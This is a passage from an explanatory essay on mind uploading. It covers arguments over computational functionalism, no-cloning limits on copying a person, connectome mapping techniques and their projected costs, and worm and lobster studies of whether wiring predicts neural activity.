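Euan McLean doubts that brains have a suitable level. He separates two claims in *Two flavors of computational functionalism* (McLean, 2024). Theoretical computational functionalism holds that a perfect simulation of a brain's physics, down to the atoms, would cause the same conscious experience as that brain. Practical computational functionalism holds that the same is true of a much coarser simulation running at normal speed on a classical (non-quantum) computer small enough to fit on the surface of the Earth.

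Anyone who hopes to be uploaded needs the practical claim to be true. McLean estimates that an atom-level simulation would take about 10^75 operations per time step, even with approximate methods that need less computation. A quantum computer might need far fewer, but a claim that depends on one would no longer be the practical claim.

In a second post, *Is the mind a program?*, McLean gives three conditions that a level of description must meet for the practical claim to hold. It must be simple enough to run on such a computer, encode everything about the brain's conscious experience, and be causally closed, meaning that its current state is enough to predict its later states without information from lower levels. For example, a model made only of spikes would have to predict later spikes from earlier ones without using the movements of neurotransmitters. McLean accepts that closure comes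 in degrees, but argues that no level of the brain meets all three conditions well. In his terms, the brain has no separation between software and hardware.

Part of McLean's case is evolutionary. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines. A brain only ever runs one mind and never has to move it, so there was no selection pressure to keep the mind independent of the tissue. Independence also takes more energy. Neuromorphic computers, which fit their programs closely to their circuits, can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* similarly argues that energy limits the range of systems that could have minds much more than thought experiments suggest. McLean adds that evolution builds on whatever is already there, like a hurried programmer who patches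 old code in many places instead of writing a clean new module.

These considerations make a tidy division less likely, but a rough one might be good enough. There was no selection pressure for minds to be portable, but there was pressure for them to be sturdy, because a brain has to keep working while its chemistry fluctuates and some of its cells die. One commenter on McLean's series pointed out that people stay conscious over a fairly wide range of acidity and often keep their abilities after losing a hemisphere. A system that tolerates this much disturbance probably doesn't depend on every low-level detail.

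McLean's main physical example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. It also carries signals between astrocytes, a type of glial cell, and these signals affect neurons. Outside cells it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and makes animals sleepy. Inside neurons it is a source of another molecule that can change their responses in less than a second. A modeller who included ATP would also have to include whatever affects its movement, such as temperature and electric fields. McLean expects the list of necessary details to keep growing until the model is too complicated to run.

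Sandberg and Bostrom had gone through a similar list in 2008 and were much less worried. They thought it very likely that an emulation would need undiscovered ion channels and neuromodulators, somewhat likely that it would need signals that diffuse between cells, and possible that it would need glia. But they rated the extra difficulty as minor or medium. For example, detailed modelling of glia would multiply the storage at least tenfold, but the processing would grow much less because glial signals change over seconds. These ratings were informal guesses, but they show that someone can accept most of McLean's biology and still expect an emulation to need detail only down to around level 6.

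Some of McLean's readers objected that showing a mechanism might matter is not enough, since fluctuations in ATP, for example, could be a source of error that a model would be better off without. He replied that with so many candidate mechanisms, at least one probably matters. That seems right, but adding one mechanism makes a model only slightly bigger. To show that the practical claim fails, he needs a great many mechanisms that matter, or a few that take an enormous amount of computation to simulate.

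### Byrnes's reply and what remained in dispute

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in comments on *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, a later post in the series, that causal closure is the wrong test because algorithms can take inputs from outside. Merge sort, for example, needs to be given a list to sort.

Some algorithms also need random inputs. Byrnes's example is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method for calculations that are too big to do exactly. The program moves at random among the possibilities, following rules that take it to the more probable ones more often, and estimates the answer from the ones it visited. Suppose a computer running MCMC outdoors gets its random numbers from a wind gauge. Reproducing that exact run would take an impossibly accurate simulation of the atmosphere, but running MCMC would not, because the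 wind isn't part of the algorithm.

Byrnes thinks the same is true of a brain. Heat jostles molecules and slightly alters a person's train of thought, so an exact rerun would require simulating the atoms. He doesn't think an upload has to be an exact rerun, and neither do Sandberg and Bostrom. He also gives a non-random example, in which a few stray connections make someone think of the Red Army, once every five years or so, after thinking about bananas. A model that left out those connections would fail a strict test of closure, but someone without them would still be essentially the same person. Another commenter suggested replacing causal closure with "abstraction adequacy", which requires the description to capture all the relevant features.

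McLean answered that he had never meant to exclude inputs or random noise. He was worried about systematic influences from below. If a model could replace a fluctuating quantity with its average, he would call the fluctuation harmless. Byrnes pointed out that MCMC would wrongly fail this test. In his made-up example, the right answer is 8.00, and two runs with different random numbers give 7.98 ± 0.03 and 8.01 ± 0.03. If the programmer replaces every random number between 0 and 1 with the average, 0.5, the program returns 942. The algorithm needs the variation but not any particular sequence of numbers.

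McLean accepted the counterexample and revised his test, using the example of a brain whose temperature varies between 38°C and 39°C. A model of that brain might work with the temperature fixed at 38.5°C, or it might need random variation, which randomly generated temperatures could supply. He would count the model as causally closed in either case. But if the model failed unless it followed the actual pattern of heat through the tissue, that pattern would be part of how the mind works.

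The two therefore agree about noise but disagree about how much of the influence from lower levels is more than noise. Byrnes expects that everything a brain does systematically comes from running an algorithm that people could understand and write in code, and he allows that gene expression and astrocytes, as well as spikes, may help to run it. So even a systematic influence would count against his position only if no short description captured it. A model could account for warmer regions firing faster with one extra number per region, but it would have to track the heat itself if the fine pattern of heat carried information about a particular memory.

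### Whether anything but living tissue could do the job

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao examines the idea that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state. She argues that a function limits the materials that can perform it, and notes that Swiss cheese would make a terrible bicycle chain. The more jobs a part does at once, the fewer materials can do them all, and the brain's parts use the same chemistry to process information and manage their own metabolism.

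She also counts the changes a neuron makes to itself as part of its output, because they alter how it will respond later. A chip that matched a neuron's spikes today but didn't undergo the same changes could respond differently later. The chip can't simply calculate all the missing chemistry, because it has to respond in time, and simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computing.

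In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar distinguishes Cao's view from Ned Block's. Block thinks that biology contributes something to consciousness beyond its functions, whereas Cao thinks biology is necessary only because nothing else can perform those functions. If Cao is right, Chalmers's principle could still be true but, as Mogensen pointed out, it would not apply to any silicon copy. Her argument applies to the algorithmic route, which relies on a free choice of hardware, but not to a copy built out of living cells.

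Cao's own summary of her view is more guarded than Pelczar's, which has her holding that only biological material will do. She calls the bet on other materials "far less favorable" than it first seemed. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about machines that reproduce one narrow ability under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter there. She also quotes a rival view from Mazviita Chirimuuta, who thinks the brain's functions may be multiply realizable even if living cells are crucial to it. Organisms keep their functions steady while their material changes, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape. If so, the patterns that matter may be visible only at some middle scale, though Cao is less confident that such a scale exists.

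Polger and Shapiro argue in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* that even if brains compute, it doesn't follow that other hardware could carry out the same computations. People may call a process computation only because a computer can model it, but digestion would also count by that standard.

Pelczar argues that two brains have the same mental properties if their output neurons respond in the same way to signals at their input neurons, whatever lies between. On this view, a gigantic set of spreadsheets could replace the brain's internal wiring, and a description of the brain could leave out almost everything inside the skull. But someone would still have to know how the person would respond to every possible series of inputs, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn this without a detailed model of the brain.

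### Aaronson and the no-cloning theorem

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that any obstacle to copying that better technology could never remove would have to come from the laws of physics. He considers the best candidate to be the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, under which no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

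The proof is short. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in the state |0⟩, in the state |1⟩, or in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose that a machine correctly copies |0⟩ to |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ to |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so what the machine does to the combination follows from what it does to the parts:

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ → α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two real copies would instead be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

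The two results match only when α or β is zero, meaning the qubit was in one of the two states the machine was built to copy. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) states the general condition that perfect copying is possible if and only if the copier knows a basis (a set of fully distinguishable states) to which the original belongs. Ordinary digital information always meets this condition. If everything that makes someone who they are is contained in a digital layer of the brain, such as which synapses exist and how strong they are to a few decimal places, the theorem does not prevent copying it.

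Aaronson thinks there is overwhelming evidence that the brain's large-scale computation and memory are classical. He asks whether that layer is cleanly separated from the quantum events beneath it. A single photon might shift a few molecules near one of a neuron's sodium channels, which could open the channel and cause that neuron, and then others, to fire. Nobody knew how much of the randomness in neurons came from quantum events and how much from ordinary heat.

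A copy with its own random-number generator could behave with the same probabilities as the original, so ordinary quantum randomness would not block copying. Aaronson's obstacle requires events to which no outside observer could assign even probabilities. He speculates that some quantum states might have survived undisturbed from the early universe, and that brains might amplify them. He is sceptical of this picture himself and says that evidence could refute it. If it were true, a scanner could still make a machine that thought and behaved like a human being, but not a second instance of one particular person. It would also remove the puzzle of the two Daves, because quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state to another place only by destroying the original.

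### Findings that would decide between the sides

McLean's temperature cases suggest an experiment. Researchers could build a very detailed model of a small circuit and replace one low-level quantity, such as the local concentration of ATP, first with its average and then with random noise that has the same statistics. If the circuit still worked, that quantity would be at most a source of noise. If the circuit worked only with the real values, the quantity's influence would be systematic, and researchers could then look for a short formula to replace those values. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a similar test on a larger scale, in which researchers compare simpler models with a "gold standard" at the highest possible resolution to see how much detail they can remove before the behaviour changes.

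Byrnes would be right about the amount of detail needed if accuracy stopped improving at around level 5 or 6, and McLean would be right if it kept improving with each added level, down to individual molecules. Measurements of neuropeptides, signalling molecules that a wiring map doesn't show, provide early evidence. Tests of accuracy can show whether a model predicts what a circuit does, but not whether it also meets McLean's condition of encoding everything about the experience.

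The best test of Cao's argument would be to try replacing a living neuron with an artificial part that does the same work for months, including changing with use as the neuron does. One success would refute the claim that only biological parts can do this work, but a failure would be much weaker evidence for the claim, since another design might work.

Aaronson wants to know whether a microscopic fluctuation takes seconds, hours or days to change a brain's large-scale activity, and what else it changes on the way. If the fluctuation left other large-scale traces, an observer could learn about it from them without touching the brain. His proposed obstacle would also disappear if physicists could trace every relevant quantum state to an earlier large-scale cause that an observer could have measured, as they can trace laser light to the laser.

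## Mapping a brain: the record so far and what a human scan would take

The copying route needs at least an accurate wiring map, whatever level of detail turns out to be enough. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, slice or swell it, photograph it at very high magnification, trace each neuron from image to image and correct the mistakes. They have finished this for worms and fruit flies, but have photographed only about a millionth of the human brain.

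### Preserving the tissue

Brain tissue starts to decay soon after its blood supply stops, so researchers preserve an animal's brain as they kill it. They pump a fixative, usually an aldehyde, through the blood vessels to bind neighbouring proteins together and hold the cells in place. Fixed tissue doesn't have to be kept alive, so researchers can then take as long as they like to map it. Zanichelli and colleagues think this is why mapping a whole mammal's wiring looks achievable, while recording all its neurons at once does not.

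A brain kept for scanning decades later needs more lasting protection. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described one method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in 2015. They fix the brain with glutaraldehyde, gradually replace much of its water with the antifreeze ethylene glycol, and cool it to about −135°C. The fluid then hardens into a glass without forming ice crystals, which would tear the cells. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for a pig's brain preserved this way.

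The judges relied on electron microscope images, which can show whether membranes and synapses are intact but not whether every receptor and signalling molecule is still there. Fixation also kills the cells irreversibly, so the method is useful only to people who expect to be copied rather than revived.

### Electron microscopy

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, so researchers have made nearly all existing connectomes with electron microscopes. They stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the membranes stand out. The images are grey cross-sections that show the outlines of cells, their synapses and the tiny packets that store neurotransmitters.

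Each image covers a very thin layer. In some laboratories a diamond knife cuts sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and a machine collects them on tape. In others the microscope photographs the face of a block, and a knife or a beam of ions then removes that layer to expose the next. An axon one millimetre long can run through 50,000 images at a spacing of 20 nanometres, so a torn or missing section, or a misaligned image, can interrupt the tracing. With the best software, as few as 0.06 per cent of neighbouring image pairs are misaligned, but that would still leave about 30 faults along the same millimetre.

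Electron microscopy shows which neurons meet and how large their synapses are, but little of the chemistry that determines how neurons and synapses function. Gap junctions, direct electrical connections between neurons, are only about 2 nanometres wide and hard to find this way.

### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy gets around the resolution limit of light microscopes by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak a fixed sample in a chemical that sets into a gel, loosen the proteins' structure so that the sample can stretch, and add water. The water makes the gel swell, which pulls the tissue apart evenly in all directions. Researchers can then set the swollen sample in a second gel and expand it again. At 24-fold expansion, an ordinary laboratory light microscope can resolve details that were about 15 nanometres across in the original tissue.

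This also makes it much easier to see molecules. Researchers can wash in glowing antibodies that attach to particular proteins, then remove them and stain for others. One group has located more than 20 proteins in a single mouse brain sample. Another group, led by Tavakoli, developed LICONN, which expands tissue about 16-fold. It produced neuron tracings about as accurate as those from electron microscopy and also showed the positions of synaptic proteins and gap junctions.

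So far this has worked only on tiny samples. LICONN's main test covered about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, point out that a human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long and become about 16 cubic metres of wet gel, nearly 14,000 times its original volume. Researchers would have to cut the brain up before or after expanding it, and Collins and colleagues found no established way to do either without losing tissue at the cuts. Gels can also stretch unevenly and tear.

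### Tracing and proofreading

Once the images line up, neural networks predict which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) belong to the same cell. Their mistakes are either splits, which break one neuron into several pieces, or merges, which join pieces of different neurons. People then correct these mistakes, which is called proofreading. Proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026). The local branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex can take 40 hours.

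Researchers have long agreed that proofreading is the bottleneck. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) made that point about manual annotation in *Autoproof*, and *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes automatic tracing as exceptionally accurate but still in need of correction. Correction is needed because even a tracing network that is right nearly everywhere will make a mistake somewhere on a long axon, and one wrong merge can give a neuron hundreds of false connections.

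The best recent results suggest that software can take over most of this work. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, which proposes many ways of joining fragments and then scores whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. It increased proofreading speed 84-fold on a high-quality set of mouse images. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) provides 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. According to the paper's summary, a single model trained on these decisions reached human-level accuracy.

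That is a big step, but the test covers individual decisions about whether to join or cut. A large neuron may need many such decisions, and errors add up over a whole brain whether a person or a machine makes them. Nobody has yet used either system to produce a complete map of a mammalian brain.

### Barcodes

Barcodes give the software a second way to identify a neuron, besides tracing its axon. In a method called PRISM, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain. Each neuron makes its own combination of these proteins, which spreads throughout the cell. Researchers expand the tissue fivefold and stain for the proteins in turn. If two fragments on either side of a damaged patch contain the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron.

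In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour and matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. E11 Bio (2024) calls this "self-proofreading".

A human brain would need more markers. With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, the number of possible barcodes is 2^25, or about 34 million, so around 2,400 neurons would share each one. Most of those neurons would be far apart, which makes the duplication less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, and the software could often tell these apart by position.

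Getting the genes into the brain's cells is harder. One of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of them when injected into the blood. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need the treatment before death, and it would not work on a brain already in cold storage.

### What researchers have mapped

| Brain | Extent of the map | State |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, about 300 neurons | About ten complete maps |
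| Adult female fruit fly | Whole brain, about 140,000 neurons | Complete, published in 2024 |
| Adult male fruit fly | Brain and nerve cord, more than 166,000 neurons | Complete by 2025 |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain | Imaged several times; Schons expected a finished map in 2026 |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 1,700 neurons proofread by January 2025 |
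| Human | 1.05 mm³ of temporal cortex, about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses | 104 neurons proofread at its release |

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first worm map in 1986, which they had traced by hand and pieced together from several animals. The adult fly map came nearly four decades later. The map of the female fly's brain drew on 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

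The male map also includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that move the body. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report 11,691 types of neuron in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Most types are the same in both sexes, but some occur in only one, and others occur in both but connect to different neurons. Differences between two people matter even more to the copying route, since a map of somebody else's brain would not contain the memories the copy is meant to preserve.

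The human sample came from an epilepsy operation. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the whole brain as 0.00007 per cent in one place and 0.000001 per cent in another. The sample's volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres is about 0.00009 per cent of a typical 1,200-cubic-centimetre brain, so the first figure is roughly right and the second is nearly 90 times too small.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in 2025 dollars for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on flies and zebrafish larvae. These figures cover the whole process, from preparing the tissue to proofreading. They don't carry over to mammals, whose neurons are larger and more complicated. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

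### The mouse as the next step

Nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at the resolution needed to trace its synapses. According to Schons's summary, the medical charity Wellcome estimated in 2023 that the job would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues independently calculate that 20 of the fastest microscopes would need about four years. The two projections agree fairly well.

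Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. That is only about three hours for each of the 70 million neurons, so the estimate already assumes that most neurons take far less than the 40 hours some require. Its cost estimates also assume that most neurons cost much less than $1,000 each, since at that price the total would be $70 billion, more than three times Wellcome's highest estimate.

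If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain held for the whole brain, 100,000 person-years would fall to about 1,200. This is why Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million, although Schons also estimates in the same essay that the first one would cost in the "low hundreds of millions". Both estimates depend on combining expansion, barcodes and automatic proofreading, which have so far worked only separately and on small pieces of tissue.

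The largest projects under way are much smaller. Two American teams are each aiming for 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 per cent of a mouse brain. In 2024 Wellcome also funded work towards complete vertebrate and mouse maps, which it describes in *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the female fly map, told The Transmitter in October 2026 about plans to focus on smaller projects for other biologists instead of another "Mount Everest".

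### A human scan in numbers

The human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Scanning it in voxels 10 nanometres per side would produce about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 and average at most about 200 million voxels a second, including stoppages. One microscope would need 6 × 10^12 seconds, or about 190,000 years. It would need twice as long at the lower speed that Zanichelli and colleagues also consider realistic.

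The estimate depends heavily on the microscope. The first three and last figures in the table are from Collins and colleagues, and the others follow from speeds that Zanichelli and colleagues report.

| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain |
|---|---|
| Electron microscopes used for a cubic millimetre in 2020 | 3.6 million |
| 61-beam electron microscope used for the human sample | 1.05 million |
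| Improved single-beam electron microscope, at its projected speed | 333,000 |
| 91-beam electron microscope, at its best sustained speed | 190,000 |
| LICONN, on a standard light microscope | 900,000 |
| LICONN samples, on a much faster light microscope | 16,000 |
| Light-sheet microscope with 4.5-fold expansion | 11,000 |

LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a whole human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A different microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast, which would cut the total to about 16,000.

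The 16,000 figure from the second calculation is optimistic because it assumes a microscope that nobody has built, with ExA-SPIM's speed and much finer optics. ExA-SPIM is fast partly because its voxels are large, about 1,000 nanometres wide. Even with 24-fold expansion, each would cover about 42 nanometres of the original tissue, which Collins and colleagues think is probably too coarse for tracing. Matching LICONN's voxels would take about 100-fold expansion.

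Another design gives some reason to think such speeds are possible. It scans the swollen gel with a thin sheet of light, then dissolves the imaged layer with ultraviolet light to reach the next. Its inventors have tested it on a mouse's olfactory bulb at twofold expansion, which was enough to follow axons but not all dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues calculate that at 4.5-fold expansion it would need about 11,000 microscope-years for a human brain. Finishing in one year would take about $3.4 billion worth of these microscopes, at $300,000 each. Additional rounds of staining would multiply the imaging time.

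Scanning a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 electron microscopes with 91 beams each. Advanced electron microscopes cost between $500,000 and $10 million each, and only a few sites in the world have several.

At two bytes per voxel, images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025. At $11 per terabyte, the price Collins and colleagues use, the hard disks would cost $22–31 billion. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making them noticeably harder to trace. At that ratio, the images would take up about 16–22 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte), which is very large but within reach of the biggest technology companies.

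Proofreading would be worse, since experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron in the human sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by 150 million people. The true figure could be higher, because the sample was only 0.17 millimetres thick and longer branches ran out of it. It could also be lower, because most neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, so they must typically be much smaller than those in the sample.

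An 84-fold saving would still leave about 1.8 million person-years of work, so a human map requires software that needs almost no human help. At today's price of $100 per neuron for small animals, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to one cent per neuron to bring the total down to about $1 billion. Assuming that proofreading is essentially automatic, Schons extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each one after that. The main expense would then be microscopes and tissue handling.

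### Why the brain has to be dead, and why there is no second attempt

None of these methods could work on a living person. Electron microscopes need stained slices, and expansion means soaking the tissue in gel and breaking down the structure of its proteins. Light scatters in brain tissue, so in mice it shows individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. MRI can image the whole brain but not single neurons. X-rays go deeper than light and can resolve synapses, but the dose damages tissue. The team that resolved synapses this way had to embed its samples in radiation-resistant resin and keep them extremely cold.

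A living brain also moves by much more than the width of an axon with every heartbeat and breath. Its synapses can change within minutes, so a year-long scan would combine wiring from different days. The scan would also have to send about 600 terabits of data out of the person's head every second, before compression.

Because scanning destroys the brain, researchers have to decide in advance what to measure. Nobody knows which molecules a faithful model needs. Schons says there might be hundreds, but the best experiments so far have stained for only about 20 in one sample. If researchers find that they missed an important molecule in a mouse, they can start again with another mouse, but they could not scan the same person twice.

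There are partial safeguards against a scan missing something important. Sections kept on tape can be imaged again, and some methods allow further staining. Tavakoli's group also trained a neural network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structure, so software might fill in some of what a scan missed. But this works only for molecules that leave a visible trace in the structure and that researchers have already measured in other brains. The safest plan is to store the brain until scans of other animals have led to working models, but that works only if the fixative has preserved whatever turns out to matter.

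## Experiments on whether wiring predicts activity

A wiring map is useful for copying a brain only to the extent that the wiring determines what the brain does. Structure-to-function inference means working out how neurons behave from their anatomy and molecules alone. If researchers could do this well, a scan of a dead brain would be enough to build a working copy; otherwise, they would also need recordings made while the brain was alive. Zanichelli and colleagues call this inference an unsolved challenge and say that data on both wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare.

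The worm *C. elegans* is the best animal for testing whether wiring predicts activity, because biologists have mapped its complete wiring and can now watch the activity of nearly all the neurons in its head at once.

### The worm signal atlas

Randi, Sharma and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons switch on when a focused beam of light hits them and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron for up to half a second, watched the others respond, and moved on to another neuron every 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

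In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6 per cent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The statistical test was strict, so the true number is probably higher. The signals could take any route through the network, and the neurons in these pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart on the wiring map.

Neurons joined by a synapse in the map were more likely to affect each other than neurons several synapses apart. But a large fraction of the directly joined pairs showed no effect, and some pairs with hardly any wired path between them showed a strong one.

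Synapse counts describe only direct links, so Randi and colleagues also built a computer model that let signals travel along every path. They took the strengths of its connections from the connectome and estimated each connection's sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, though, R², the usual measure of fit, was below zero, which means the model did worse than guessing the average response every time. When the researchers let a computer choose the best strengths and signs for the existing connections, the fit improved but was still poor.

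Some of the mismatch may come from the model, because its timescales and other settings were assumed. The worms also crawled more slowly than normal with the added genes switched on, at about 0.02 millimetres a second compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. But the lack of effect in some directly joined pairs and the strong responses between some poorly connected neurons don't depend on the model.

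### Signals outside the synapses

Part of the explanation is that neurons also release neuropeptides, short signalling proteins that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that can't properly release the packets that carry neuropeptides. These worms had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their signals matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly.

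The effect is clear in a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing synapses. The model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, but the responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. All three types carry receptors for peptides that RID makes.

A search of the remaining data found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way. Their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs, and some took less than a second. This speed was surprising because biologists had mostly thought that neuropeptides adjust a neuron's excitability slowly.

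A separate group mapped which worm neurons make each neuropeptide and which carry its receptor. The Transmitter's *Plugging invisible gaps in the synaptic connectome* reports that the worm's neurons have, on average, more peptide connections than synaptic ones. The map shows only possible connections, because a cell may have a receptor without receiving much of the peptide. Still, it suggests that recording peptides and receptors as well as synapses could improve the copying route. Randi and colleagues point out that signaling by diffusion may work unusually well in a tiny worm. Mammals have neuropeptides too, including in the cortex, but these signals may be slower, weaker or more local in their larger brains.

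### Follow-up work on the worm

Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues got a much more encouraging result from the same recordings in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. They built a fairly simple model in which one neuron can act directly on another only where the connectome has a synapse. They fitted the strengths of these connections to the recordings and tested the model on worms they had left out. Its predictions matched the responses of individual neurons 92 per cent as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other, which is close to the best any model could do.

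Two further checks suggest that the model's performance depended on the wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connectome but kept the same number of connections, the model did much worse. When they also allowed connections that the connectome lacks, it did no better. Leifer said in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

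This is compatible with the neuropeptide results, because the model may have represented some peptide signals as passing through indirect wired routes. Creamer accepts that signalling outside the synapses could matter a lot for particular connections, and that differences between worms may hide some of it. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, suggested testing the model on a better-understood part of the worm, such as its sensory pathways.

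For the copying route, the important difference between the two studies is the source of the connection strengths. Strengths taken from anatomy predicted the signals badly, while those fitted to recordings predicted them well. The recordings came from stimulating neurons one by one in more than a hundred genetically identical animals, and no person has that many genetically identical copies.

The worm's signalling network also differs from its wiring in larger-scale organisation. In *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025), Leifer's group divided the worm's neurons into communities, once by their synapses and once by their signals. The two divisions mostly differed, except around the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Only one pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, was among the most highly connected in both networks. In 2026, *Synchronization properties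 in C. elegans* compared the signalling communities with groups of neurons from a simulation based on the wiring, and also found meaningful differences. That comparison is looser, because the two sets of neurons didn't match exactly and the simulation left out signalling beyond the synapses.

### Why one wiring diagram allows different behaviour

A connectome alone doesn't determine neural activity, because the same connections can serve different functions. Suppose neurons A and B each have one synapse onto neuron C. When A or B fires, it adds the strength of its synapse to a running total, and C fires if the total reaches its threshold. The connectome shows both synapses but not their strengths or C's threshold.

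| Version | Strength of A | Strength of B | Threshold of C | A fires alone | B fires alone | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 | C fires | C fires | C fires |
| Weak synapses | 2 | 2 | 3 | C silent | C silent | C fires |
| Strong synapses | 5 | 4 | 8 | C silent | C silent | C fires |

Recording from C would rule out the low-threshold version if C stayed silent when A fired alone. It couldn't distinguish the version with weak synapses from the one with strong synapses, because the two respond identically to every input.

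The two circuits are still different. If a neuromodulator lowers C's threshold by 1, the version with weak synapses starts firing for A or B alone, because an input of 2 reaches the threshold of 2. The version with strong synapses doesn't, because an input of 5 or 4 falls short of 7. Someone who copied the wrong version would see no error until the brain's chemistry changed.

Real neurons have many more unknowns. Each has several kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* describes how different mixtures of channels can produce similar spikes, so a recording of the spikes rarely shows which mixture a neuron has.

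### Twenty million versions of a three-cell circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how large this ambiguity is in a circuit whose function is well known. A small cluster of neurons in the lobster produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives its stomach muscles. Three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order. Prinz and colleagues modeled each group as a single neuron and connected the three model neurons with seven synapses.

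They then tested the combinations. They had five versions of one neuron, five of another and six of the third, each with a different mixture of ion channels. Four synapses could each take five strengths and the other three could each take six, which gives 5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³, or 20,250,000 circuits. To decide which worked, they compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters.

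452,516 circuits produced a rhythm within the range seen in real lobsters. Every combination of neurons appeared among them, and all but one of the synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum. In one pair of circuits with nearly the same rhythm, every value the researchers compared differed at least threefold.

If real lobsters vary as much as the models do, a circuit doesn't need one exact set of values to work, so small errors in scanning a brain to copy it might be harmless. But only 2.2 per cent of the model circuits were successful, so someone who knew the wiring and chose the other values at random from the same list would fail about 49 times in 50. A map of the synapses doesn't show which combinations of values work together.

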